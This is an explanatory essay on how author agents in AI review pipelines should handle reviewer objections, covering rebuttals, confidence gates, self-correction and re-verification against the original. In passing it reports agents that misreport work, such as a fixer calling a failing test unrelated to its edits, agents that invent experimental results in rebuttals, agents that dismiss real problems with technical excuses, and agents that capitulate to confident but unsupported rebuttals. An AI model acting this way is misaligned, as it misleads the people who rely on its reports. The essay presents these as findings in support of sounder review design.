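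Zou and colleagues tested the system on 100 papers. Senior conference reviewers, called area chairs, had labelled each part of the papers' human reviews as valid or invalid. The weaknesses the system listed matched the valid human ones with an F1 of 50.23 out of 100. Removing the author's rebuttals lowered the score to 45.19, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. Filtering through rebuttals therefore brought the final list closer to the valid human criticisms.

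It is less clear that DIAGPaper avoids invalid criticisms. Zou and colleagues report a score of 14.92 for it on this measure, against 18.80 for GPT-4o alone (lower is better). But to get the score, they divide the overlap with invalid human criticisms by a measure of success on valid ones, so that a system can't score well by writing nonsense that matches nothing. The overlap itself, worked out from their figures, was about 40% for DIAGPaper and 41% for GPT-4o, so nearly all the improvement comes from doing better on valid criticisms.

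The filter may also remove many valid objections. It kept only about 40% of the original weaknesses on average, so if it never discarded a valid one, the reviewers' precision was at most about 40%. In the human reviews, 79% of the labelled segments were valid. If the reviewer agents were that precise, a filter that removed 60% of their objections would discard about half of the valid ones, even if it caught every invalid one. The agents may well be much less precise than people, but Zou and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded weaknesses were valid.

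The 0.4 threshold is based partly on which criticisms led human authors to revise their papers. If an author made a pointless change to satisfy a mistaken reviewer, the criticism would count as valid. The threshold could therefore reflect some of the capitulation that a contest protocol is supposed to prevent.

Most of the system's remaining errors, 71.4% in a small human evaluation, were factually plausible but excessive criticisms, such as demands for far larger experiments. An author agent can't refute these from the paper, because the paper doesn't contain the experiments. Code reviewers raise similar objections when they ask for features that nobody needs.

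Rebutting 36 weaknesses could also take up to 216 messages if each side writes one message per round. The author agent never revises the paper, so the trial tests how well rebuttals filter objections, not how they affect the final work.

### Do rebuttals reward persuasion?

A rebuttal round works as intended only if the reviewer yields to good answers and resists bad ones. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two models raised their scores for 100 conference papers by an average of 0.53 points out of 10 after reading confident rebuttals that contained no evidence.

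Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, tested whether rebuttals made reviewer agents more accurate. They took 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and compared the agents' recommendations with the conference's decisions. After an author agent wrote a rebuttal, all three types of reviewer they examined in detail did worse:

| Reviewer's emphasis | F1 before rebuttal | F1 after rebuttal |
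|---|---|---|
| Theory | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Clear explanation | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Experiments | 70.7 | 60.4 |

Sahu and colleagues attribute the drop to papers that the agents recommended accepting after the discussion but that the conference had rejected. They suspect that the agents deferred too much to the author. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so the conference's decisions are an imperfect standard, but the scores should still have risen if the rebuttals had mostly corrected the agents' errors.

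The author agent in this experiment already had an evidence rule, which required its rebuttal to cite either the reviewers' claims or the relevant literature. The rule was weak because an author can quote a reviewer accurately without answering the point. The agent could also offer to release code or run more experiments, and a reviewer that raised its score in return would be rewarding work that didn't exist yet. Because the agent answered all the reviews in one document, it could concentrate on the objections that were easiest to answer.

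Human reviewers also respond to more than evidence. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that clarifications backed by evidence could help raise reviewers' scores, but so could simply stating agreement or disagreement. Vague or evasive defences tended to leave scores unchanged.

### How far evidence rules help

The best answer to this problem is to require evidence that someone other than the author can check. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, a developer's undated account, describes a tool that does this and has reviewed over 500 pull requests. All its figures are self-reported and have not been independently audited. Each of the tool's 22 reviewer agents has a matching developer agent, which rules every objection valid, invalid or ambiguous. To rule an objection invalid, the developer agent must cite specific code that disproves it. Ambiguous objections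 go to a person.

In one example, a reviewer objected that a component was unused, and the developer agent found two places outside the change where the program used it. The reviewer could confirm this by opening the files, regardless of how confident the reply sounded. In another, a reviewer flagged a database query that lacked the usual protection against showing one customer's data to another. The developer agent traced seven related files and found that they all filtered the data by hand, as intended.

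Across nine pull requests with 112 objections, the developer agents ruled 101 valid, eight invalid and three ambiguous. The page calls the 7% ruled invalid the false-positive rate. But this rate counts only the objections that the developer agents rejected, so an agent that accepted every objection would have a rate of zero, even if some were wrong. People check about a tenth of the invalid rulings each week, which could reveal some wrongful rejections, but the page describes no regular check of the much more common valid rulings.

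The page also warns that developer agents can start finding technical excuses to dismiss real problems. To limit this, the system monitors how often each agent rules objections invalid and doesn't let developer agents overrule specialist reviewers in areas such as security. A typical review costs $0.50 to $3.00 and takes two to ten minutes, according to the same page.

A rule requiring evidence fails if nobody checks the evidence. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) found that models often invented experimental results when asked to write rebuttals directly, and it proposes a system that verifies its material before writing. In a dispute over code, the harness can run the author's command and check that any cited line exists, but someone has to judge whether that line answers the objection.

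Another precaution is to limit how much of the argument the other side sees. Agarwal gives some of the agents that try to refute a suspected flaw only the claim, without the supporting agent's reasoning, so that they don't adopt its framing. A rebuttal round could similarly send the reviewer the author's command and its result without the author's commentary. In the leap-year case, seeing that "2000-02-29" returned a date would be enough for the reviewer to withdraw the objection.

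That doesn't work when the dispute is about judgement. One example is the earlier objection to keeping encryption keys in the same database as the records. The author might reply that the database is well protected and that moving the keys would make the system harder to run. It could cite real code for both points and still be wrong about the risk. A reviewer agent might well withdraw the objection just because the reply is fluent, so objections like this should stay on record for a person to see, even if the reviewer withdraws them.

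## Can the author's own confidence decide when to revise?

Failing tests and rebuttal rounds both make extra work for the reviewer. A confidence gate, which permits a revision only when the author agent's confidence is high enough, takes less work, and a team can add it without the reviewer's help. But author agents are poor judges of their own work, and criticism can distort their judgement further.

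### Permission to skip

The simplest way to make revision depend on the author's confidence is to say so in its instructions. On tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, Imbue tried several softer alternatives to its baseline instruction to fix the issues in the review. One told the fixer agent to address the issues "when you are confident the fix is correct", and another told it to skip any issue it wasn't confident it could fix safely.

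All the softer versions stopped the severe regressions caused by Claude Sonnet, the weaker fixer. Claude Opus, the stronger one, performed about the same under all of them. The exact wording hardly mattered, so permission to leave things alone may have helped Sonnet more than a standard of confidence did.

Imbue ran a reviewer on 15 patches that already passed every test, to see what review does to sound code. The reviewer objected to eight, and one of those regressed after the fixers responded. One failure in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%, so the trial shows that responding to a review can break working code, but it is too small to estimate how often.

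Most of the eight objections were also legitimate: six asked for tests that the patch lacked, and two raised real issues or possible edge cases. The trial therefore mostly covers bad responses to legitimate objections. The softer wording suits that problem because it concerns the fix, but it protects less against a false objection. For example, an author that is sure it can safely delete the century rule from the date function will pass this gate, even though the reviewer is wrong about 29 February 2000.

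Shorter reviews also led the weaker fixer, Sonnet, to make smaller changes. Over 64 trials, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after reading full review comments and 19 after reading summaries, while Opus averaged 11 and 9. In one task, the original patch passed 16 of 17 tests. Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary, and the patch still passed 16. When it read the full comments instead, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the patch passed only eight tests.

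Imbue doesn't report how many sound objections the fixers skipped once they were allowed to. It advises letting people handle whatever the fixer skips. The fixer's confidence may also be unreliable. In the rounding case described earlier, Sonnet ran the tests after its edit, saw one fail, and recorded that the failure was unrelated to its changes. An agent that misreads its own test results like this could easily report confidence in its fix.

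A similar instruction has had mixed results when models review their own answers. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, repeated a published procedure that tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. With an extra round to settle conflicting answers, the procedure had raised a GPT-3.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 74.9% to 78.5%. In the repeat, the scores of two newer Qwen models fell from 81.8% to 81.5% and from 89.5% to 88.2%. Most of that small loss came from answers the scoring program couldn't read, and the instruction hardly changed the models' answers.

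### How confident is confident enough?

The right threshold depends on the harm that each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that an objection is right, *A* the harm of accepting a wrong objection, and *R* the harm of rejecting a right one. Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting has an expected harm of *pR*. The author should accept when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which rearranges to

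*p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

Suppose a needless edit to the date function wastes three hours on average, because somebody may have to track down a bug it introduced. Leaving a real defect in place wastes one hour, because users report it quickly. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If 60% of the reviewer's objections are right and the author can't tell which, *p* is 0.6 for all of them and the author should reject every one. To accept a particular objection, the author needs evidence that raises its *p* above 0.75.

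The formula assumes that accepting a correct objection leads to a good repair. If the repair works only with probability *s*, and a failed repair does no further harm, the threshold becomes *A*/(*A* + *sR*). If *s* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. A weak author should therefore be harder to persuade than a strong one, which fits Imbue's finding that only the weaker fixer gained much from permission to skip.

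### When does a second attempt help?

An author can also be right to doubt its work and still make it worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate the two effects of asking a model to correct its own answers. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that the answer is correct after revision if it was correct before. The critique score, CS, is the probability that it is correct after revision if it was wrong before. If Acc is the share of first answers that are correct, then

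accuracy after revision = Acc × CL + (1 − Acc) × CS.

If an author is right 80% of the time, keeps 90% of its correct answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones, revising every answer lowers its accuracy from 80% to 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78). With the same keep and repair rates, revision would help any author whose first drafts were right less than 75% of the time. Improving an author's first drafts can therefore make revision harmful, even if its skill at revising stays the same.

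Yang and colleagues found both gains and losses in accuracy among real models. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, keeping 91.7% of its correct answers and fixing 44.9% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It kept 96.8% of its correct answers, but it had so few wrong ones to fix that the losses outweighed the gains.

They then tried to change Llama3-8B's behaviour with different prompts. Asking the question again gave an average CL of 90.9% and CS of 29.3% across three benchmarks. A prompt that stressed confidence raised CL to 96.2% but halved CS to 14.6%. A prompt that encouraged the model to find errors raised CS to 48.7% but cut CL to 67.8%. By the formula, the plain question gives the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks. The confidence prompt preserved more correct answers than the plain question, but accuracy was lower overall because the model corrected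 fewer wrong ones.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting. Yang and colleagues trained models to produce the correct final answer from a question and a first answer that was either right or wrong. This improved both CL and CS compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

CL can't stand in for the wrongful acceptance rate, because it doesn't fall when a false complaint leads to a harmless edit.

### Gates before and after the revision

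A gate can act before or after the author revises. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, points out that only a gate that acts before revision saves the work of writing one, because it decides from the first answer alone. A gate that acts afterwards can compare both versions and might detect a bad revision. If the author makes that comparison itself, the outcome still depends on its opinion of its own work. An outside check of the revision is a separate protocol.

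Chen and colleagues work out when a gate of the earlier kind pays. Suppose it sends a share *T* of the wrong answers for revision and a share *F* of the correct ones. If revision repairs and damages the selected answers at the usual rates, accuracy changes by

(1 − Acc) × *T* × CS − Acc × *F* × (1 − CL).

If the author with 80% accuracy revises everything, *T* and *F* are both 1 and accuracy falls by two points. A gate that sends 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones to revision gives 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, a gain of two points. For this author to gain anything, the gate has to send wrong answers to revision at more than 1.33 times the rate of correct ones.

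A fair test compares the gate with both never revising and always revising. Otherwise, readers could credit the gate with gains that come from revision itself. Zhang makes both comparisons for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks, covering 82 combinations of model and task. The gates are small statistical models that use features of the first answer, such as its token probabilities, length and format, to predict whether revision will help.

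| Benchmark | Combinations in which always revising lowered accuracy | Gates that beat both never and always revising |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 20 of 28 | 19 of 25 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| Corr2Cause (inferring cause from correlation) | 9 of 26 | 5 of 25 |

Gates did well on BoolQ, where revision was usually harmful. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything, and 86.0% with a gate. The median gain over first answers was much smaller, at 0.5 percentage points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K.

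A gate can also block useful revisions. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised everything, but stayed at 56.1% with its gate. If an outside reviewer had prompted these revisions, the gate would have wrongly rejected many of them.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the tuning and test questions were separate for every combination. Zhang's formula also has a weight, equivalent to *A*/*R*, for how bad a spoiled answer is relative to a missed repair, but in the experiments the two always count equally.

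In one prompt for arithmetic problems, Zhang told the model to keep its answer unless it found a concrete contradiction. With OLMo-3-7B, this gate was strict enough to prevent corrections as well as new errors. The model had the same 533 correct answers out of 1,319 before and after revision. It chose to keep its answer in 869 cases, and in another 432 it gave no explicit verdict, so the system kept the answer by default.

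Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested 25 combinations of model and task, using Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The two smallest models changed many answers, usually for the worse, and no confidence signal picked out the good changes well enough. The larger models changed so few answers that even a perfect gate would have gained at most 3.6 points over always revising or never revising, whichever was better. Only the largest Qwen model on trivia questions looked promising. When they fixed the confidence signal in advance and tried the gate on new questions, it gained half a point, which was not reliably better than revising randomly chosen answers.

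They also found that much apparent self-correction is better formatting. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed to gain 14.5 points from revising its answers to multiple-choice exam questions. But 13.8 of those points came from questions where the scoring program couldn't read the first answer, often because the model had run out of space before stating it. Revision could look similarly useful in a coding pipeline if some first drafts fail only because the patch is malformed. A format check would address those failures without requiring the author to reconsider its solution.

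On programming tasks, the two larger Qwen models changed the text of 18% to 43% of their programs during revision, depending on the model and the benchmark. The share of programs that passed the tests changed by −0.6 to +2.4 points, so most of these edits made no difference to the score.

### What carries over to an outside reviewer

Neither study has an outside reviewer. The model reconsiders its answer without new information, whereas an objection may contain information that the author lacked. The formulas still apply to an author agent, but the measured rates probably don't. A gate still needs to be compared with both simple policies.

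One difference is that a reviewer selects which drafts come up for revision. Suppose the author with 80% accuracy writes 100 drafts, and the reviewer objects to 8 of the 80 correct ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. If the author revises all 22, with the same CL and CS as before, it spoils 0.8 correct drafts on average and repairs 4.2 wrong ones, for a net gain of 3.4. Revising all 100 would lose two. A good reviewer already acts as a gate, so a second gate is useful only if it improves on revising every draft the reviewer objects to. If the reviewer instead objects to half of all drafts at random, the author spoils four and repairs three, a net loss of one that a gate could prevent.

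A specific objection can also change how well the author revises. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that failed to find errors could correct them once told the location. A correct objection supplies that location, so CS should be higher than in self-correction. But a wrong objection is a request to change a specific piece of sound code, which could easily be worse than a general request to check again.

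Outside evidence can mislead in the same way. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer factual questions from memory and then revise its answers using Wikipedia passages. Asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, the model correctly answered Anne Boleyn. The first passage it received confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to her. An author agent could likewise read a reviewer's accurate quotation of the leap-year rule and wrongly conclude that its own correct function violates the rule.

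Across 25,870 questions, revision corrected between 9.3% and 13.4% of all drafts and made about 3% wrong, depending on the search method. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained two gates to decide when to revise. One predicted whether the first answer was correct, and the other predicted whether revising would turn a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. The second prediction is closer to the author's actual decision, since the author may be unable to fix a wrong draft. That gate scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than always revising, while the gate that predicted only correctness scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true gained less than 0.1 points.

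Even the better gate, trained on nearly 135,000 examples with known outcomes, let through 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. To train a gate for its own author agent, a team would have to collect many objections, let the agent respond to each, and test both versions of the code. Few teams have that much data, so most will have to rely on a simpler measure of confidence.

### Ways to estimate confidence

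The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask it for the probability that its work is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In one version of the prompt, the second agent had to look for bugs first.

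A useful estimate must rank correct patches above wrong ones. AUROC, a standard measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate | AUROC | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
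| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high and barely distinguished good patches from bad. An author that trusted them would dismiss many correct objections because it believed its patch was probably fine. These models are older than the Opus 5.5 reviewer mentioned earlier, and newer ones may give better estimates.

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates and may have improved the ranking for Gemini and Claude, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line patch that added a field to a list an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting agent traced the code further, found that a later function would drop the field, and put the chance at 25%. The patch failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

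If the only problem is that the estimates are too high, a team can correct them by comparing past estimates with past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01, a much larger improvement than from the bug-finding prompt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence can help to rank cases but isn't a probability until it is recalibrated. The acceptance threshold requires a probability, so a team should recalibrate a stated "80%" before using it there.

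Recalibration can't improve a poor ranking, however. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated yet carry no information about which predictions are right. If 60% of a reviewer's objections are right, an author that gives each one a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its gate would accept either all of them or none.

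A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. These token probabilities let a program measure how strongly the model favoured its answer without asking it. A related method asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability of "Yes". In the trial by Chen and colleagues, the two smallest models each attempted three tasks, and the best signal for each of the six combinations of model and task had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.79.

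A patch is harder to score than a short answer because most of its tokens are routine code, and the mistake may lie in a single token or in an assumption the agent made much earlier. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) therefore estimates a coding agent's success from its whole sequence of actions, using token probabilities or the model's internal states. Reading internal states requires access to the model itself, and some commercial services don't even return token probabilities.

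Repeated sampling works with any model. The author answers the same question several times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence. For the leap-year objection, five fresh copies of the author could each decide whether the function rejects 29 February 2000. Running five copies costs about five times as much as running one, and if the model misunderstands the specification, all five may agree on the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues planned to include repeated sampling in their comparison but dropped it because too many sampled answers were unreadable. In Bui's trial, described earlier, a majority vote among three replies prevented the most damage but fixed the fewest defects.

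### How criticism shifts confidence

If an author agent estimates its confidence after reading an objection, the estimate may mostly measure the effect of being criticised. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this effect with questions about the latitude of cities. A Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters chose between two answers, and the researchers recorded its confidence from the token probabilities. A second prompt then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy.

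By Bayes' rule, a reasoner facing two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily when the prompt hid its first answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is justified | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

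Advice that is right half the time on a two-option question carries no information, yet it often changed the model's answer. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer in 39% of cases when the prompt showed the model its own first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Seeing its own answer also made the model more confident when it received no advice, even though it had no new information. GPT-4o showed the same tendencies. An author agent that still has its original conversation may therefore be less likely to revise than one that starts afresh, without being any better at assessing the objection.

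The questions were short and factual, and the adviser gave no reasons. A real objection comes with an argument, which could make an author's response either more sensible or more submissive. The results still suggest measuring confidence before the author learns of the objection. For the leap-year dispute, a program could ask a fresh copy of the author whether the function accepts 29 February 2000, without mentioning the objection.

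The program could then combine the answer with the reviewer's record. Suppose the copy gives a 90% chance that the function handles the date correctly, and that the reviewer raises such an objection against 70% of defective functions and 10% of sound ones. The chance that the objection is right is then 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 44%, which is well below the threshold of 0.75, so the author would leave the code alone. But if the copy is overconfident and the true chance is only 60%, the same calculation gives 82%, and the author should have accepted the objection. Kaddour and colleagues found average errors at least as large as this 30-point gap, although for whole patches rather than single requirements. When an objection falls below the threshold, it is therefore better for the author to ask the reviewer for a failing test than to dismiss the objection.

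## What is gained by keeping the original and re-verifying?

A confidence gate relies on the author agent to judge its own work, which it does poorly. Another approach lets the author revise but keeps the original in place until an agent or tool that took no part in the dispute has checked the objection and compared the two versions. A wrong objection can then waste a revision, but it can't make the work worse unless the comparison also fails.

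### The procedure

1. The harness saves the original, along with the tests as they stood before the dispute.
2. The author revises on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the project on which nothing else depends.
3. A fresh checker receives the objection, the original code and the specification, but not the argument between author and reviewer. It decides whether the objection is true.
4. The harness runs both versions on the same tests, including any reproducing test that has passed validation. If the work is prose, a judge compares both versions on criteria chosen in advance.
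5. The revision replaces the original only if it is better. Otherwise the original stands.

The checker and the comparison answer separate questions, so the outcome depends on both:

| | Revision is better | Tie | Revision is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objection is true | Adopt the revision | Keep the original and look for a test that shows the defect | Keep the original and try another repair |
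| The objection is false | Adopt the revision on its own merits | Keep the original and close the objection | Keep the original and close the objection |

A revision can be better even though the objection is false, because an author may notice a different bug while it is editing.

After a failed repair, the next attempt should start from the original. *Harness Compilation* (2026), in which a model rewrites the software around a smaller model, compares two procedures. In the first, each edit builds on the latest proposal, even if it was rejected. In the second, each edit builds on the last accepted version, and the latest rejection is shown separately. The second procedure also lets the model propose no change, and ends when the model does so twice in a row. *RubricOpt* (2026) similarly keeps the existing clause of a scoring guide if a proposed edit to it fails fixed checks on its evidence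 or size.

### How much damage could a comparison undo?

There seems to be no published trial of the whole procedure on reviewers' objections, but several studies cover parts of it, and some show how often revisions do harm. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), a system that searches for investment signals, recorded 73 revisions whose scores could be compared with those of the earlier versions. Thirty scores improved and 43 declined. The revisions weren't a random sample, but adopting them all would have lowered more scores than it raised.

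From Zhang's counts, we can work out how accurate a comparison of original and revised answers has to be. Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes/no questions and then revised its answers, correcting 122 wrong ones but making 159 right ones wrong, so its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. A perfect comparison would have kept the 122 corrections and restored the 159 right answers, raising accuracy to 93.1%.

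A real comparison will sometimes choose the wrong version. Suppose that whenever exactly one of the two answers is correct, it picks that answer with probability *q*. Compared with never revising, the number of correct answers changes by

122*q* − 159(1 − *q*),

which is positive when *q* is above 159/281, or about 57%. In general, if revision spoils *S* answers and fixes *F*, the comparison has to be right more than *S*/(*S* + *F*) of the time. A modest judge would be good enough for this model. An author whose revisions spoil nine answers for every one they fix would need a judge that is right over 90% of the time, and a team might do better not to revise at all.

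### What counts as better?

As under the failing-test rule, the revision should pass at least one test that the original fails, and fail none that the original passes. A higher total score isn't enough, since a revision could pass two tests that the original fails but fail one that it passes. Both versions have to be run on the saved tests, since the author may have edited the tests along with the code.

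The harness can also run both versions on many inputs and check only those where the outputs differ. For the date function, it could try 29 February in every year from 1600 to 2399. The correct original and a revision without the century rule would differ only in 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The checker then only has to look up those six dates in an established calendar library. If both versions give the same output on every input, the edit was probably redundant.

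Judging a revision of prose takes at least two measures. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting both the newly supported claims in a revised answer and whether the sound content of the original survived. It cites an editing model, EFEC, that raised a score for how well sources supported the text by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent in only 16.0% of cases. Those edits would have looked like an improvement if only support had been measured.

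A language model judge's choice may depend on which version comes first. *Rehearse* (2026), which ranks proposed changes to machine-learning experiments before running them, has a judge compare each pair in both orders. A vote counts only if the same proposal wins both times. Comparing an original with its revision this way would take two calls, and a split verdict would be a tie.

Reversing the order of the original and the revision doesn't help if the judge overlooks the revision's fault both times. *The Blind Curator* (2026) describes agents that collect skills and are supposed to retire the bad ones. If the judge tends to report failures as passes, the retirement step never receives the evidence it needs. The same bias would prevent the original from being restored, without any visible error, so a team should sometimes plant a revision it knows is harmful and check that the original is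 restored.

### Why a tie should favour the original

If the original and the revision tie, the comparison found no benefit from the change. The change still adds work, and it may have broken something the tests don't cover. The original may also have been in use for a while, in which case people would probably have noticed its worst faults. If ties went to the revision, a reviewer that always found a new objection could force changes indefinitely.

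Keeping the original when the tests show no difference loses many good revisions if the tests miss most defects. Suppose an author makes 100 revisions, of which 50 repair a defect, 20 break something and 30 make no difference. If the tests detect four in ten of the repairs and breakages, the harness adopts 20 repairs and rejects eight breakages. The other 72 revisions are ties, made up of 30 repairs, 12 breakages and 30 needless edits. Keeping the original in those cases avoids the breakages and needless edits but loses the 30 repairs, which are 60% of the total. If the tests detect nine in ten, the ties include only five repairs and two breakages.

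In the leap-year case, a test suite that covers only 2023 and 2024 would show a tie between the defective function and its correct repair. The harness would then keep the defective function, which rejects 29 February 2000. Writing a test for the disputed date before the comparison prevents this. If the checker has confirmed an objection but nobody can write such a test, a tie is weak evidence about the repair, and the objection should stay open.

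### A blind contest between versions

In *Autoreason*, which has not been peer reviewed, SHL0MS (2026) tested a process in which the unchanged text competes with its revisions. In each pass, a critic lists problems with the current text, a second agent revises it, and a third combines the two versions. Three fresh judges then rank all three texts without knowing which is which. The current text wins ties, and the process stops once that text has won twice in a row.

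The method did best with a fairly weak author, Claude Haiku 3.5. On three writing tasks, a final panel of seven judges ranked the method's text first every time. Ordinary critique and revision over 15 passes averaged 16.3 out of 42, while the unrevised first draft scored 33.7. With nothing to stop bad edits, some documents lost more than half their words.

However, Claude Sonnet 4 was used both to choose between versions and as the final panel, so the revisions may have been partly fitted to Sonnet's preferences. In another trial, with Haiku judging during revision, the result still beat the unrevised draft, but by a smaller margin, 20.7 to 18.3 out of 28.

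The method failed on an open-ended design task with a stronger author, Sonnet 4.6. The current text won only six of 50 passes because the judges kept preferring the combined version. A panel ranked the final result last of five, even though the judges had preferred each replacement to the text before it. Requiring a wider margin of victory made the process stop sooner, but the result was still poor. The method did win when the task was limited to 500 words and eight fixed facts. A contest protocol should therefore compare a much-revised version with the first draft as well as with the version just before it.

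SHL0MS also reports gains on programming problems, but those figures don't measure the value of keeping the original, because in that experiment the model analysed its failures and revised its work without a contest between the revision and the original.

The contest takes about six model calls per pass, and SHL0MS estimates 60 to 150 calls for a typical task. A dispute over one objection would normally need only one pass.

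People who compare versions don't always see a clear benefit from revision either. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), subject experts picked the best of three responses, an original and two kinds of revision. When they picked the one revised in response to a critique, they said it needed no more work in 52% of cases, compared with 42% when they picked the original. That difference could easily be due to chance. The study recommends revising only responses whose estimated quality is too low.

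### A fresh context

A second check is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first agent's mistake. The easiest way to make it independent is to run the same model in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of work, including Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 produced them all and planted five errors in each. It then reviewed them in four ways:

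| Type of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically reliable, so a fresh session was better for a second look, but not clearly better than a single review in the original session.

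The first version of the paper claimed a broader advantage, but Song later found that this advantage came from one of three runs. Song also excluded another run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Agarwal cites the earlier result as evidence for using fresh reviewers, and that evidence is now weaker.

Even the remaining result may not be due to context alone. The work was in Korean, but the model wrote its fresh reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean. The scoring program partly relied on matching words in the reviews to Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered the fresh sessions' scores.

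A fresh check takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work. The reviewer that saw the original request did slightly worse, but a checker of a specific objection needs the specification. For example, whether 29 February 1900 should parse depends on which calendar applies.

### A different model family

A fresh session doesn't remove the blind spots that copies of one model share. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's benefit by subtracting the solver's overall accuracy from the accuracy of the answers the checker approved. If 60% of all answers are correct and 75% of the approved ones are, the benefit is 15 percentage points.

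Checking by another model family gave the largest gains. Self-checking gave the smallest, possibly because some models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3. Models that solved more problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family.

Song added reviewer models from other developers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). A single GPT-5.4 review was not reliably better than one from a fresh session of Claude, but the two models found partly different errors. Together, one review from each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5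 Flash, was no better than self-review.

Outside reviewers also raised new kinds of wrong objections. About 9% of their false alarms apparently came from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist. Song classified these by keyword and didn't check them by hand. An author agent that obeyed such an objection might remove a working feature.

Models from different companies are also less independent than they might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different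 companies. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added about two percentage points to the agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than five.

These percentages don't directly give the risk in a dispute. Two agents that are both wrong about a yes/no question always agree, so the risk depends on how often the checker is wrong about the same objections as the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer raises 40 wrong objections and the checker is wrong 20% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, it endorses eight of the 40. If it shares the reviewer's misconception in half the cases, it endorses at least 20.

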